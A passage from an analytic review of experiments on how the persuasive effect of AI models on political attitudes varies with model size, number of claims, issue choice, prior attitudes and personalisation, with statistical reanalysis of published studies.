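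The two studies imply different effects per claim. At 0.30 pp per claim, making 25 fewer claims should have reduced the constrained AI's effect by 7.5 pp, but the reduction was 4.2 pp. A logarithmic relationship fits both studies better. Going from 12 claims to 37 is about 1.6 doublings, so the 4.2 pp difference implies 2.6 pp per doubling. In the 2025 study, the average condition produced 5.6 claims and an effect of 9.4 pp, while the conversations that the researchers predicted would be most persuasive had 22.5 claims and an effect of 15.9 pp. That is a 6.5 pp increase over two doublings, or about 3.2 pp per doubling. The second figure is probably too high an estimate of the effect of claims, because those conversations also had the best models, prompts and training.

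None of this shows that the claims themselves cause the persuasion. The strategies were assigned at random, but a prompt to provide facts changes the number of facts and also leaves less space for stories and questions. Among the 13 groups, debaters differ from crowd workers in skill and motivation as well as in how many claims they make.

Three other results suggest that claim count is only part of the explanation. In one, a reward model picked the most promising of several replies. For the Llama models, this added 2.32 pp of persuasion but only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 pp per claim, the extra claims explain about 0.35 pp, or 15% of the gain, so the reward model must mostly have been selecting for something else.

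Coaching raised the debaters' claim count by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, to roughly 4.6. The constrained AI made about 12 claims but was no more persuasive than the coached debaters, although a gain of 2.6 pp per doubling of claims would predict a lead of about 3.6 pp. Evidently, the debaters either persuaded more with each claim or lost less by being slow than the AI did.

The information prompt also made GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 less persuasive in the American tests of frontier models, so the facts a model adds can apparently displace something more persuasive.

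The claims also do not have to be true to persuade. In the expert study, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did (R² of 0.89 against 0.75). But when Hackenburg and colleagues told Llama 405B to use made-up information, it made slightly more false claims and was, if anything, a little less persuasive than with the ordinary information prompt.

Language models are poor substitutes for human audiences in these experiments. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested how often models could change each other's answers. The success rate rose from 46% to 66% when the persuading model included its reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless padding of the same length still gave 62%, and repeating the conclusion gave 71%. Human readers would surely not find padding that convincing, so a study that used models as its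 audience could easily mistake the effect of length for the effect of better arguments.

### Whether a length limit hides gains from size

At the rates measured in the expert study, a 200-word limit would leave room for about four to seven claims. The ordinary AI in that study made about 1.9 claims per 100 words, and the constrained AI made about 3.4.

Seven claims is about as many as the average condition produced in a whole conversation in the 2025 study, so the limit would reduce the persuasive effect of a typical model of that period very little. It could matter a great deal for a model that makes more claims. With the information prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation. At 2.6 pp per doubling, cutting 25 claims to seven would lower its effect by nearly 5 pp. The loss would be smaller if claims matter less than the simple correlation suggests,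 as the results for the reward model and the debaters both imply.

A limit of this kind could flatten the top of a scaling curve without changing the rest, which would fit the results so far. The curve for single messages levelled off slightly among the largest models, but its overall slope per tenfold increase in parameters was about the same as the slope for conversations. Most of the models used to estimate those two slopes were small or old enough that they may not have been able to produce many more than seven good claims.

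But a length limit would not necessarily disadvantage the largest models most. The information prompt raised the claim count significantly less for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o than for the March 2025 version, and the two differ in post-training but not in estimated size. Short messages might therefore hide the benefits of better post-training more than the benefits of size.

How a length limit affects the scaling slope also depends on why extra claims persuade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* lists several possibilities that its data cannot separate. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. People might also take the number of claims as a sign of a strong case. If they do, a small model could get much the same benefit by making many poor claims, and removing the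 length limit would raise the level of persuasion without steepening the slope. If persuasion depends on finding the right argument, larger models might need fewer attempts, and their advantage could even be greatest in short messages.

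## Evidence on issue choice and prior attitudes

The 24-model study of single messages provides the most direct evidence on how issue choice affects the scaling slope, because models of every size generated persuasive messages on all ten of its issues. Other experiments show which people are easiest to persuade and on which issues. They provide less evidence about slopes, though a small persuasive effect limits how steep a slope can be.

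### Slopes on ten American issues

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated how much persuasion varied between their ten issues, both in its level and in its slope per natural-log unit of parameter count.

| | Level (pp) | Slope (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 5.77 | 1.26 |
| Standard deviation across issues | 2.32 | 0.87 |
| 95% interval for that standard deviation | 1.21 to 4.41 | 0.52 to 1.56 |
| Standard deviation as a share of the average | 40% | 69% |

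Relative to their averages, the increase in persuasive effect with model size varied more between issues than the effect itself did. In the preprint's example, messages for ending affirmative action had small effects that grew little with model size, while messages for increasing the privatisation of veterans' healthcare had much larger effects that grew faster. The researchers suggest that people are more receptive on issues with lower *salience*, meaning issues that get less public attention. That fits this pair, since Americans have argued about affirmative action for decades and few have probably thought much about privatising veterans' healthcare.

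In absolute terms, model size matters more for veterans' healthcare. Relative to each issue's average effect, it may matter about equally for both issues. The published estimates allow a partial check of this.

If issues only added a constant to every model's effect, all ten slopes would be the same, which is hard to reconcile with their estimated standard deviation of 0.87. If receptivity only multiplied effects, slopes would vary by the same proportion as levels, 40%, which gives a standard deviation of 0.51. The estimate of 0.87 is higher, but the standard deviation of the levels is so uncertain that multiplication alone could produce a slope standard deviation of up to about 0.96.

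The correlation between level and slope would be 1 if receptivity only multiplied effects. The estimate is 0.35, but its interval of −0.43 to 0.86 is too wide for it to be much help either. With only ten issues, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant, even if the levels and slopes are measured without error. It would take about 60 issues to have a good chance of distinguishing a true correlation of 0.35 from zero.

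The correlation also depends on the model size at which the level is measured. As a matter of arithmetic, an issue with a steep slope will tend to have large effects among large models and small effects among small ones. Based on the published standard deviations, the correlation would have been about 0.8 if the researchers had measured the level at ten times the average model size, and about −0.5 at a tenth of it. It would be more useful to test whether the ratio of slope to level is the same on every issue. Anyone could calculate these ratios from the public data, but each issue's slope is probably uncertain by about ±0.7 pp.

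Slopes may also differ between issues for reasons unrelated to people's attitudes. Four of the ten stances contain the words "should not", and three of these are double negatives, such as the stance that solitary confinement for juveniles should not be banned. Small models may have argued for the wrong side of these more often, which would make the slope steeper. Comparing task-completion scores between issues would show whether this happened.

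### From ten issues to other issues

The average slope of 1.26 has a standard error of about 0.31. Most of this uncertainty comes from having only ten issues. If they were a random sample from a population of issues whose slopes have a standard deviation of 0.87, their average would typically miss the population average by about

0.87 / √10 ≈ 0.28

even with a perfect measurement of each issue's slope. More participants would therefore help little, since an unlimited number would only reduce the standard error from 0.31 to 0.28. Spreading the same 25,982 people over 40 issues would reduce it to about 0.20.

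The slope on any one new issue is much less certain than the average. Combining the spread between issues with the uncertainty of the average gives a standard deviation of √(0.87² + 0.31²), or about 0.92. A rough 95% range for the slope on a new issue is −0.6 to 3.1 pp per natural-log unit, or −1.3 to 7.1 pp per tenfold increase in parameters. This assumes that slopes follow a bell curve and that the standard deviation between issues is 0.87. If that standard deviation is instead at the low end of its interval, the range per natural-log unit narrows to 0.1 to 2.4 pp, and at the high end it widens to −1.9 to 4.4 pp. Model size may well make almost no difference on some issues, but the negative values are not evidence that larger models persuade worse on any of them.

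These calculations treat issues as a sample from a larger population, just as researchers usually treat participants. Much experimental work treats the issue as fixed, so its margins of error apply only to the issues tested. Clifford and colleagues point out that researchers often develop a general theory about policy attitudes and then test it on a single topic, such as the environment. In *Estimators for Topic-Sampling Designs*, Clifford and Rainey use "topic" for any important detail that an experiment has to fix. For example, an experiment on whether people follow their party's position has to name a particular policy. Their remedy, *topic sampling*, is to run many of the possible experiments in parallel.

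*The limits and strengths of single-topic experiments* emphasises that how much one topic can reveal depends on how similar effects are across topics. Scaling slopes do not look very similar across topics. With two issues, as in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, the average slope would have a margin of error of about 1.2 pp per natural-log unit even with unlimited participants, which is nearly as large as the slope.

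The same problem affects the slope of 1.83 pp that Hackenburg and colleagues estimated for uniformly tuned models in conversation, because it is based mostly on ten issues. If slopes on British issues vary by 69% of their average, as in the single-message study, the published interval of 1.42–2.25 would widen to about 1–2.7 for British issues in general. The variation might be smaller in conversations, but nobody appears to have published an estimate.

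The larger set of 697 issues in that study comes close to topic sampling. The second experiment had 27,605 participants, or about 40 per issue, which is far too few to estimate an effect on each issue but enough to estimate an average across all of them. With so many issues, drawing a different set would barely change that average. But the experiment included only two uniformly tuned models, so it can't estimate the slope well. Combining its issues with the first experiment's range of models would have solved both problems.

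### How researchers chose the issues

Random sampling is an idealisation here, because researchers screened their issues in ways that could affect the results:

| Issues | Source | Screening |
|---|---|---|
| 10 in the single-message study | An earlier experiment on short messages, which took its stances from the website ISideWith | People had proved persuadable; average Democrats and Republicans both held fairly moderate views; mix of liberal and conservative stances, and of more and less polarised topics |
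| 10 in the conversational study | YouGov polls | Different policy areas; moderate public support; balance of liberal and conservative stances |
| 697 in the conversational study | YouGov topics and stances written by GPT-4o | Relevant to British politics, but not too specific to Britain and not directly about individual people |
| 10 in the study of expert persuaders | British policy stances | Elite debaters voted for the stances they expected to argue most persuasively |

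The requirement that people had already proved persuadable on an issue probably matters most. It makes sense for an experiment that compares models, since an issue on which nobody changes their view can't show differences between them. But it raises the average effect above what a random selection of issues would show. If greater receptivity multiplies every model's effect by the same factor, it also raises the absolute slope of persuasion against model scale by that factor.

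The requirement of moderate support leaves out stances that one party almost unanimously accepts or rejects, including stances on many of the issues that campaigns spend most of their effort on. It also leaves out stances that nearly everyone supports, where arguing in favour can raise support only a little, and stances that nearly everyone opposes, where support could rise much further.

Even the 697 issues omit some important kinds of political choice. Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to filter YouGov's 611 topics down to 384. The filter removed topics about individuals, which excluded questions about candidates and party leaders, even though concern about AI persuasion is often about elections. GPT-4o also wrote equal numbers of left and right stances within each sub-topic, which is fair but doesn't reflect how often people encounter each kind of argument.

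In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the human debaters chose their stances, and the AI had to argue the stances they had picked. This gave the humans an advantage, so the AI's lead might be larger on other stances. But its average effect could be smaller on stances that are harder to argue.

### Position, strength, salience and knowledge

If two people both answer 20 on a 100-point scale, one may still be much easier to persuade than the other. One may have picked a number almost at random, while the other may have campaigned on the issue for years. They have the same *position* but differ in the *strength* of their attitude, meaning how certain they are of it or how important it is to them. They may also differ in how much they know about the issue. Salience is a property of the issue, not the person, although people are more likely to hold strong and informed views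 on salient issues.

*Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation* (2026) points out that on contentious issues, many respondents are already at one end of the scale and will not move. The paper revisits a survey of 1,700 people on how knowing someone in a particular group, such as gay people or people who recently lost their jobs, affects related political views. Most of the estimated effects were between 0.05 and 0.1 points on a five-point scale, or about 1 to 2.5 pp. To judge whether such estimates are plausible, the paper considers what share of people could change their minds at all. It assumes that perhaps a third have strong negative views on the target issue, but stresses that some of its assumptions are arbitrary.

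By the same reasoning, receptivity can be defined as the share of people who can be moved. Suppose a small model moves these people by 5 percentage points and a large one moves them by 10. If 60% of people are movable on an issue, the average effects are 3 and 6 points. If only 30% are movable, the effects are 1.5 and 3 points, so the gain from model size is half as large in absolute terms and the same in relative terms. But the large model might also move people whom the small one cannot. If it could move 45% of people on the more entrenched issue, its average effect there would be 4.5 points, and the gain from size would be 3 points on both issues. Strong attitudes therefore reduce the absolute gain from size if the people who hold them resist all arguments, but may not if they resist only weak ones.

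Most of the available evidence is about people's initial position on an issue. In the conversational study, Hackenburg and colleagues found an average effect of 15.2 pp among people who initially disagreed with the model's stance, compared with 9.4 pp among all participants. Initial opponents can move further toward that stance, and they may also have heard fewer of the arguments for it.

The study also offers a clue about how position affects the gain from a better persuader. The researchers used machine learning to find the 500 conversations that combined the most persuasive models, prompts and training:

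| | Average condition | Most persuasive conditions | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 9.4 pp | 15.9 pp | 6.5 pp |
| Initial opponents | 15.2 pp | 26.5 pp | 11.3 pp |

Better persuasion increased the effect much more among opponents in percentage points, but by a similar proportion (74%, compared with 69% overall), as expected if participants' initial positions multiply effects. If model size worked the same way, a slope of 1.83 pp among all participants would be about 3.0 pp among opponents. This is only a guess, because the comparison mixes size with prompting and training, and few of the 500 conversations may have been with opponents.

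In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, AI's advantage over human persuaders was also larger among people who initially agreed less. It was 8.7 pp at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 pp at the 75th. The researchers note that people who already agreed had less room to increase their agreement, which may explain part of this difference. Of the people who initially opposed their assigned stance, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking with a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

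Issue knowledge mattered less than initial attitude. The advantage was 7.0 pp among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 pp among those who knew more. This would make sense if AI persuades partly by supplying facts, since informed people will have already heard more of them. Of the 14 participant characteristics the researchers tested, only initial attitude and issue knowledge clearly changed the size of the advantage.

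AI's advantage over humans also varied between the ten stances, from 3.0 to 9.6 percentage points, a range of 6.6 points. Given the number of conversations on each stance, chance alone would probably produce a range of about 4 points, so some of the variation is likely real. This suggests that the difference between a stronger and a weaker persuader can depend heavily on the issue, even among issues that debaters picked for the same reason, although the comparison here is between AI and humans rather than between large and small models.

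These results bear on a limitation of the single-message study, whose participants leaned liberal, Democratic and female. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that if such people are unusually easy to persuade, the study probably overestimates all effects uniformly, which need not change how they vary with model size. This holds only if the overestimate is the same number of points for every model, rather than the same proportion of each effect. Six of the ten stances are also conservative by American standards, including work requirements for Medicaid and tighter border restrictions. A liberal-leaning sample would include a larger share of opponents of these stances than the general population, and so might show larger effects and a steeper slope.

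### Candidates and a ballot measure

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments for *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. Three used questions about candidates, which the large British issue set excluded. In these, an AI argued for one of the two leading candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The fourth, with about 500 people, was about a 2024 Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise and regulate psychedelics. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025).

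The table gives the difference, on a 100-point scale, between people who heard the case for one side and people who heard the case for the other. If both sides persuade equally well, each moves people by half this difference. The Canadian and Polish figures are for the standard version of the AI.

| Choice | Difference between the two sides (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Harris or Trump | 2.9 | 2.0 to 3.7 |
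| Carney or Poilievre | 10.0 | 7.5 to 12.6 |
| Trzaskowski or Nawrocki | 9.9 | 6.7 to 13.2 |
| Psychedelics measure, people without extreme views | 22.7 | 17.0 to 28.5 |

The difference was about eight times as large for the ballot measure as for the American presidential election. The comparison is not quite fair, because the ballot figure covers only the 193 people whose initial views were not extreme, while the presidential figure covers everyone. Across all ballot participants, the effect was still nearly 10 points in the direction the AI argued for, compared with about 1.4 points for the presidential candidates.

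Familiarity is a plausible explanation. Most Americans had long-held views of Donald Trump, who was running for the third time, while probably few people in Massachusetts had thought much about regulating psychedelics. But the ballot measure was also less tied to party loyalty. Candidate choice was easier to influence in Canada and Poland, although those experiments also used different AI models. In the American election experiment, conversations about policy had roughly twice the effect of conversations about the candidates' personalities.

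Lin and colleagues did not set out to vary model size, but the effects they found limit how steeply persuasion could increase with size. If the AI moved people an average of 1.4 points towards its presidential candidate, a smaller model could do at most 1.4 points worse, unless it drove people away. Over a hundredfold range of model sizes ending at that AI, the slope could therefore be at most about 0.7 points per tenfold increase. The larger effect on the ballot measure allows for a much steeper slope, but does not show that there is one.

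The ballot experiment also helps separate the effect of attitude strength from that of limited room on the scale. The researchers had the AI argue for the measure to strong opponents and against it to strong supporters. Compared with control groups, the 99 strong opponents moved by 14.8 points (6.0 to 23.7) and the 209 strong supporters by 5.6 points (2.3 to 8.9). Both groups had plenty of room to move, so the scale cannot easily explain this difference. Perhaps the supporters held firmer views or knew more about psychedelics, but the difference is barely distinguishable from chance. The opponents probably moved at least as much as people without extreme views, so an extreme answer does not reliably indicate a fixed opinion.

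The American election experiment, in which researchers also asked people how likely they were to vote, provides a clearer example of a ceiling. The median answer was already 100%. Among Harris supporters below 100%, the stated likelihood of voting was 5.2 points higher after a conversation with a pro-Harris AI than after one with a pro-Trump AI. Among those already at 100%, the difference was only 0.5 points. The corresponding figures for Trump supporters were 4.0 and 0.8 points. Using this question to compare large and small models would produce a very shallow slope, because half of the participants could hardly report any increase.

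How closely a question matches what the AI argued for also makes a large difference. After the conversations about the psychedelics measure, Lin and colleagues asked about several related policies. These are the results for people without extreme views:

| Question | Difference between the two sides (points) |
|---|---|
| Vote on the ballot measure | 22.7 |
| Legalising psychedelics | 16.1 |
| Legalising drugs in general | 8.9 |
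| Legalising synthetic drugs | 5.3 |
| Legalising cannabis | 2.6 |
| State or federal control of drug legalisation | 0.0 |

The last two results are not statistically significant. All six come from the same conversations, so differences in the arguments or the participants can't explain why the results differ. If the effect shrinks by the same proportion for every model, a scaling study that measured support for legalising drugs in general would presumably find a slope less than half as steep as one that asked about the ballot measure.

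In Canada and Poland, the conversations focused on the policy issue each participant considered most important. The effects on candidate preference varied by issue, but this variation is hard to interpret because people who care most about healthcare differ from those who care most about immigration. Either the people or the issues could explain why one group moved more. Randomly assigning issues, as both scaling studies did, avoids this problem. The average effects of about 10 points still show that people can be persuaded about candidates even when the conversation concerns an issue they care about.

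### Model size and attitude strength

No published analysis appears to test whether the scaling slope differs between people with strong and weak attitudes. The evidence on initial opponents concerns which side people took rather than how strongly they held their views, and the comparisons of AI with human persuaders do not vary model size. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more persuasive than GPT-5 overall, but not when the chatbots argued against participants' prior views. However, the estimates are imprecise and the models' sizes are unknown.

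Strong prior attitudes could make the scaling slope flatter or steeper. The slope would be flatter if people with strong attitudes ignore any argument, or if they already know the facts that a larger model would add. It would be steeper, at least in relative terms, if they can dismiss a mediocre argument but not a good one. AI's advantage is a little smaller among knowledgeable people, which slightly favours a flatter slope, but knowledge is not the same as attitude strength, since uninformed people can also hold strong opinions.

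The data to test this may already exist. In the conversational study, Hackenburg and colleagues recorded how confident people were in their attitudes and how important the issue was to them, and used both to personalise some of the models. Researchers could compare the slopes of more and less confident participants who started at similar positions on the scale. If starting positions differed, the comparison would partly measure the ceiling, because confident people tend to give more extreme answers.

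A test of whether the slope differs between less and more confident people could detect only a large difference. The slope among uniformly tuned models has a standard error of about 0.21 pp per tenfold increase in compute. Splitting the participants into two equal groups would raise this to about 0.30 pp for each group's slope and 0.42 pp for the difference between the slopes. The test would probably detect a difference of 1.2 pp, such as a slope of 2.4 pp among less confident people and 1.2 pp among more confident ones, but it would usually miss a difference of 0.6 pp.

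## Evidence on personalised persuasion

Persuasion is personalised when the arguments depend on who receives them. Personalisation could steepen the scaling slope, because larger models may be better at tailoring arguments. Telling a model that someone is a 58-year-old nurse who votes Conservative helps only if the model can identify arguments that might appeal to her. Writing one message for everyone doesn't require this ability. If larger models are better at it, studies of generic messages, such as the 24-model study, underestimate how much size matters when the persuader has personal data.

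Personalisation makes persuasion scale more steeply with model size only if larger models gain more from personal data than smaller ones do. An average gain from personalisation does not show whether they do.

A model can get personal information from data that researchers supply in advance, such as age, party or the person's stated reasons for an opinion, or from what the person writes during a conversation. Experiments usually vary only the supplied data, so even the "generic" model in a conversation can adapt to the person's replies.

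### Messages tailored to personal data

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, tested whether giving a model data about the reader makes a single message more persuasive. Their 8,587 American participants first reported ten attributes, including age, religion, occupation and party. Most then read a message of about 200 words, written by GPT-4, on one of four issues, while a control group read nothing. For each message, the researchers randomly gave GPT-4 one to nine of the reader's attributes, the same number of incorrect attributes, or none.

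| Issue | No personal data (pp) | Correct data (pp) | Incorrect data (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.37 | 8.02 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.94 | 7.29 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 8.37 | 5.62 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 1.07 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 6.20 | 4.83 | 3.12 |

On average, correctly tailored messages did slightly worse than untailored ones, but the difference was not significant (P = 0.226). That P-value implies an interval for the gain from tailoring of roughly −3.6 to 0.8 pp, which rules out a large benefit but not a small one. Each additional attribute added 0.13 pp, which was also not significant.

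Tailoring made messages significantly less persuasive on China and NATO but not on digital privacy, where its estimated effect was positive. There was little room for tailoring to help on renewable energy, because support was already very high and no kind of message had much effect.

Hackenburg and Margetts suggested that the best arguments on these issues may appeal to most people. Alternatively, GPT-4's picture of what particular groups believe may have been wrong or stereotyped. A more capable model might not make that mistake, and they expected that later models, or conversations, could show a benefit from personalisation that their study did not.

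The psychologists Teeny and Matz objected that Hackenburg and Margetts had barely personalised their messages and should have used psychological traits instead of demographics. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), Matz and colleagues had found that ChatGPT could write effective messages matched to traits such as personality and moral values. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts accepted that the personalisation had been slight, but pointed out that campaigns can actually obtain demographic data. They also noted that several of the studies cited against them had not directly measured attitude change in a randomised experiment.

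*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) reports that people judged political ads matched to their personality to be more persuasive than generic ones in Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky's *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence* (2024). As in OpenAI's tests, people could judge a message persuasive without changing their minds.

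### Debates with and without personal data

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence for personalisation. In the study, 900 Americans took part in 600 short online debates on 30 topics. Participants debated either GPT-4 or another person, and in half the debates the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Both sides made an opening argument, a rebuttal and a conclusion. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

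The study measured the odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent's side. When GPT-4 had participants' personal data, these odds were 81.2% higher than with a human opponent who had no data (95% interval 26.0 to 160.7%). When GPT-4 did not have the data, the odds were 21.9% higher, which was not statistically significant.

The 81.2% figure combines any advantage of GPT-4 over humans with any benefit from the personal data. Isolating the effect of the data requires comparing GPT-4 with and without it. The original paper reported a significant difference between these conditions (P = 0.04), but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, found a calculation error. The correct estimate is a 48.7% increase in the odds (interval −2.9% to 127.6%, P = 0.07). The corrected paper no longer concludes that personalisation made GPT-4 more persuasive.

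Salvi and colleagues also grouped the topics by strength of opinion. Their working paper, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), defines a topic's strength as

strength = average of |3 − agreement|

where 3 is the neutral answer and the ratings come from a separate survey. This measures how far people's positions are from the middle, not how certain they are. Whether to keep the penny in circulation was a low-strength topic, animal testing a medium one, and considering race in college admissions a high one.

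Personalised GPT-4 had a significant advantage over human opponents on low- and medium-strength topics, but not on high-strength ones (+64.2%, interval −14.7% to 216.1%). This is poor evidence that personalisation works less well where opinions are more extreme. The interval easily includes the overall figure of 81.2%, there were only 50 debates per condition in each group of topics, and the comparison is again with humans.

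### Three methods in conversation

In their 2025 conversational study, Hackenburg and colleagues tested personalisation on a much larger scale and with richer data. They used three methods:

- They added the participant's initial rating and written explanation of it to the model's instructions.
- They fine-tuned models on conversations that, in about half of cases, came with this information plus nine further items, such as age, ideology, party and confidence in the attitude.
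- They gave the same information to the reward model that chose between possible replies.

Across all methods and experiments, personalisation added 0.43 pp (0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 pp without it, an increase of about 5%. Telling the models to use facts and evidence added 2.29 pp over the basic instruction. The supplement divides the personalisation result into eleven estimates:

| Experiment | Models | Persuasion training | Gain from personalisation (pp) | 95% interval |
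|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, ten stances | Uniformly tuned | None | 0.06 | −0.54 to 0.66 |
| First, ten stances | Developer-tuned | None | −0.06 | −0.77 to 0.65 |
| First, larger issue set | GPT-4o | None | 0.62 | 0.23 to 1.01 |
| Second | Uniformly tuned | None | 0.25 | −0.43 to 0.93 |
| Second | Uniformly tuned | Fine-tuning | 0.02 | −0.81 to 0.85 |
| Second | Uniformly tuned | Reward model | 0.89 | 0.02 to 1.77 |
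| Second | Uniformly tuned | Both | 0.94 | 0.06 to 1.81 |
| Second | Developer-tuned | None | −0.20 | −1.55 to 1.16 |
| Second | Developer-tuned | Reward model | 0.78 | −0.60 to 2.17 |
| Third | Developer-tuned | None | 0.77 | 0.12 to 1.42 |
| Third | Developer-tuned | Reward model | 0.35 | −0.32 to 1.01 |

No estimate exceeds 1 pp, although several intervals extend above that. The estimates vary about as much as they would by chance if the true gain from personalisation were 0.43 pp everywhere, so they give little reason to conclude that personalisation works best with a reward model.

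### Why the estimates differ

*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) calls the findings on personalisation conflicting and contrasts the large British study with GPT-4's success against human debaters. The two results conflict much less when they are expressed using the same comparison and scale.

The 48.7% increase in the odds and the 0.43 pp estimate are on different scales. If half of the people who debated the generic GPT-4 ended above some point on the agreement scale, a 48.7% increase in the odds would raise that share to about 60%. Salvi and colleagues also fitted a linear model, in which the 81.2% advantage over humans corresponds to 0.36 points on the five-point scale, or 9 pp on a scale from 0 to 100. Converted in the same proportion, the gain from personal data is about 6 pp, with an interval from roughly −0.4 to 12 pp. This conversion is crude, but the interval just includes 0.43 pp.

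The difference in sample size is enough to explain the disagreement. The comparison between personalised and generic GPT-4 is based on 150 debates of each kind, whereas the British study had tens of thousands of conversations. Small experiments also tend to overestimate an effect when their results are statistically significant or nearly so. The pooled British estimate therefore deserves much more weight, at least for conversations like those in the British study.

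The benefit of personalisation could still be larger in debates. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it could make few points, and knowing which to choose may have helped. They found no notable difference in style between personalised and generic debates, and suspect that the personal data changed which arguments GPT-4 raised. In a long conversation, a model can try many arguments and might find one that works without personal data.

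A model's ability to adapt during a conversation may also matter. In the British study, people discussed their own opinions over several turns, so a generic model could learn from their replies much of what the personalised model had received in advance. In the debates, participants argued for randomly assigned sides, so what they wrote may have revealed little about their real reasons. If so, the data supplied to GPT-4 would have included more that it could not learn from the exchange.

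Results from single messages suggest that neither explanation is the main one. A single message is short and allows no adaptation, so under either explanation supplied data should be especially useful there. But Hackenburg and Margetts found no benefit, and the targeted messages of Argyle and colleagues did about as well as their generic ones.

### Longer histories and memory

In everyday use, a chatbot may have access to months of earlier conversations, which contain far more information than a short questionnaire. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) ran a five-day experiment with 992 people who discussed relationships with a model for 15 to 20 minutes a day. The model received summaries of the earlier sessions for one group, a profile based on a long survey for another, and no personal information for a third group.

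How competent, useful and close the AI seemed to people changed over the five days, mainly because of repeated contact rather than personalisation. The personalised models did produce some differences in how people sought advice and shared information.

This is weak evidence about political persuasion because the models gave advice and did not argue for a policy. Akbulut and colleagues also planned their sample to detect differences of 0.3 standard deviations. That is about 6 to 7.5 pp on a typical 0–100 attitude scale, so an experiment of this size would almost certainly miss a gain of 0.43 pp. They also did not vary model size. A longer history could favour larger models because it offers more to infer and contains more irrelevant detail to ignore, but this is conjecture.

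### Personalisation and model size

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* found only one study that explicitly implemented personalisation, and lists how personalisation interacts with model capabilities as an open question. The British study could help answer it, because its first experiment randomised personalisation across ten uniformly tuned models. But the supplement reports the gain from personalisation by experiment, type of model and persuasion training, not by model size.

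The closest published comparison is between uniformly tuned and developer-tuned models. When the estimates in the table are weighted by their precision, the average gain is 0.35 percentage points for uniformly tuned models and 0.48 points for developer-tuned models. The difference of 0.13 points has a margin of error of about 0.4 points, and the two groups differ in post-training as well as size.

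The average gain does limit some possibilities. Among the ten uniformly tuned models in the first experiment, it was 0.06 pp, with an upper limit of 0.66 pp. Suppose personalisation did nothing for the smallest model and helped steadily more as compute increased. The ten models are on average 1.74 tenfold steps above the smallest, so the slope could then be steeper by at most

0.66 / 1.74 ≈ 0.4 pp

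per tenfold increase in compute, compared with an overall slope of 1.83 pp.

That limit no longer holds if personalisation makes small models worse. If it reduced the smallest model's persuasive effect by 1.7 pp and increased the largest's by 2.0 pp, with the others in between, the average change would still be about 0.06 pp but the slope would be 1 pp steeper. This is plausible because bad tailoring can backfire. Messages based on incorrect data did significantly worse than untailored ones in the experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts, and *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) found the same for donation appeals aimed at the wrong kind of person. A small model that misreads a correct profile might produce similarly mismatched messages.

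The debates weakly suggest that some persuaders use personal data better than others. Access to the data raised the odds of agreement by 48.7% for GPT-4 but lowered them by 15.7% for human opponents, a difference of borderline statistical significance. However, the humans had only a few minutes to read the data and write their arguments, so the difference may reflect speed more than skill.

A direct test would use the British study's public data to compare the gain from personalisation across the ten models. Judging by the published standard errors, its margin of error would be about 0.6 pp per tenfold increase in compute. It could therefore detect a slope 1 pp steeper with personalisation, but not one 0.3 pp steeper.

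## Pooled studies and a field experiment

A recent study that pools many persuasion experiments and a recent field experiment among people using AI for their own purposes help check whether results hold beyond a single experiment. Neither provides a scaling slope, but the field experiment gives a reason to think that slopes estimated from surveys are steeper than they would be in everyday use.

### Seven studies of AI and human persuaders

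*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, by Lukas Hölbling, Sebastian Maier and Stefan Feuerriegel of LMU Munich, pooled experiments that directly compared language models with human persuaders. The search, which ended in May 2025, found 112 records, but only seven studies met the criteria. They provided 12 estimates and included 17,422 participants. Nearly half of the participants came from one study of political chatbots, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025).

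The studies measured different things, such as support for a policy or compliance with a persuader during a quiz. Hölbling and colleagues therefore converted each result to *Hedges' g*, the difference between the AI and human averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers, with a small correction for sample size. The pooled difference was 0.02 (95% interval −0.05 to 0.09), so AI and humans were about equally persuasive on average. The newest model in the pool was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* supersedes this result for later models.

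The 12 estimates differed much more than they would by chance. About three-quarters of the variation between them reflects real differences rather than sampling error (*I*² = 76%). The researchers tested whether the model, the format or the topic could explain these differences, but none did so significantly on its own. Relative to humans, one-shot messages did slightly worse than interactive conversations, by 0.05, but the interval ran from 0.20 worse to 0.10 better. That test compared eight one-shot estimates with four interactive ones, although the paper's list of studies contains seven one-shot and five interactive.

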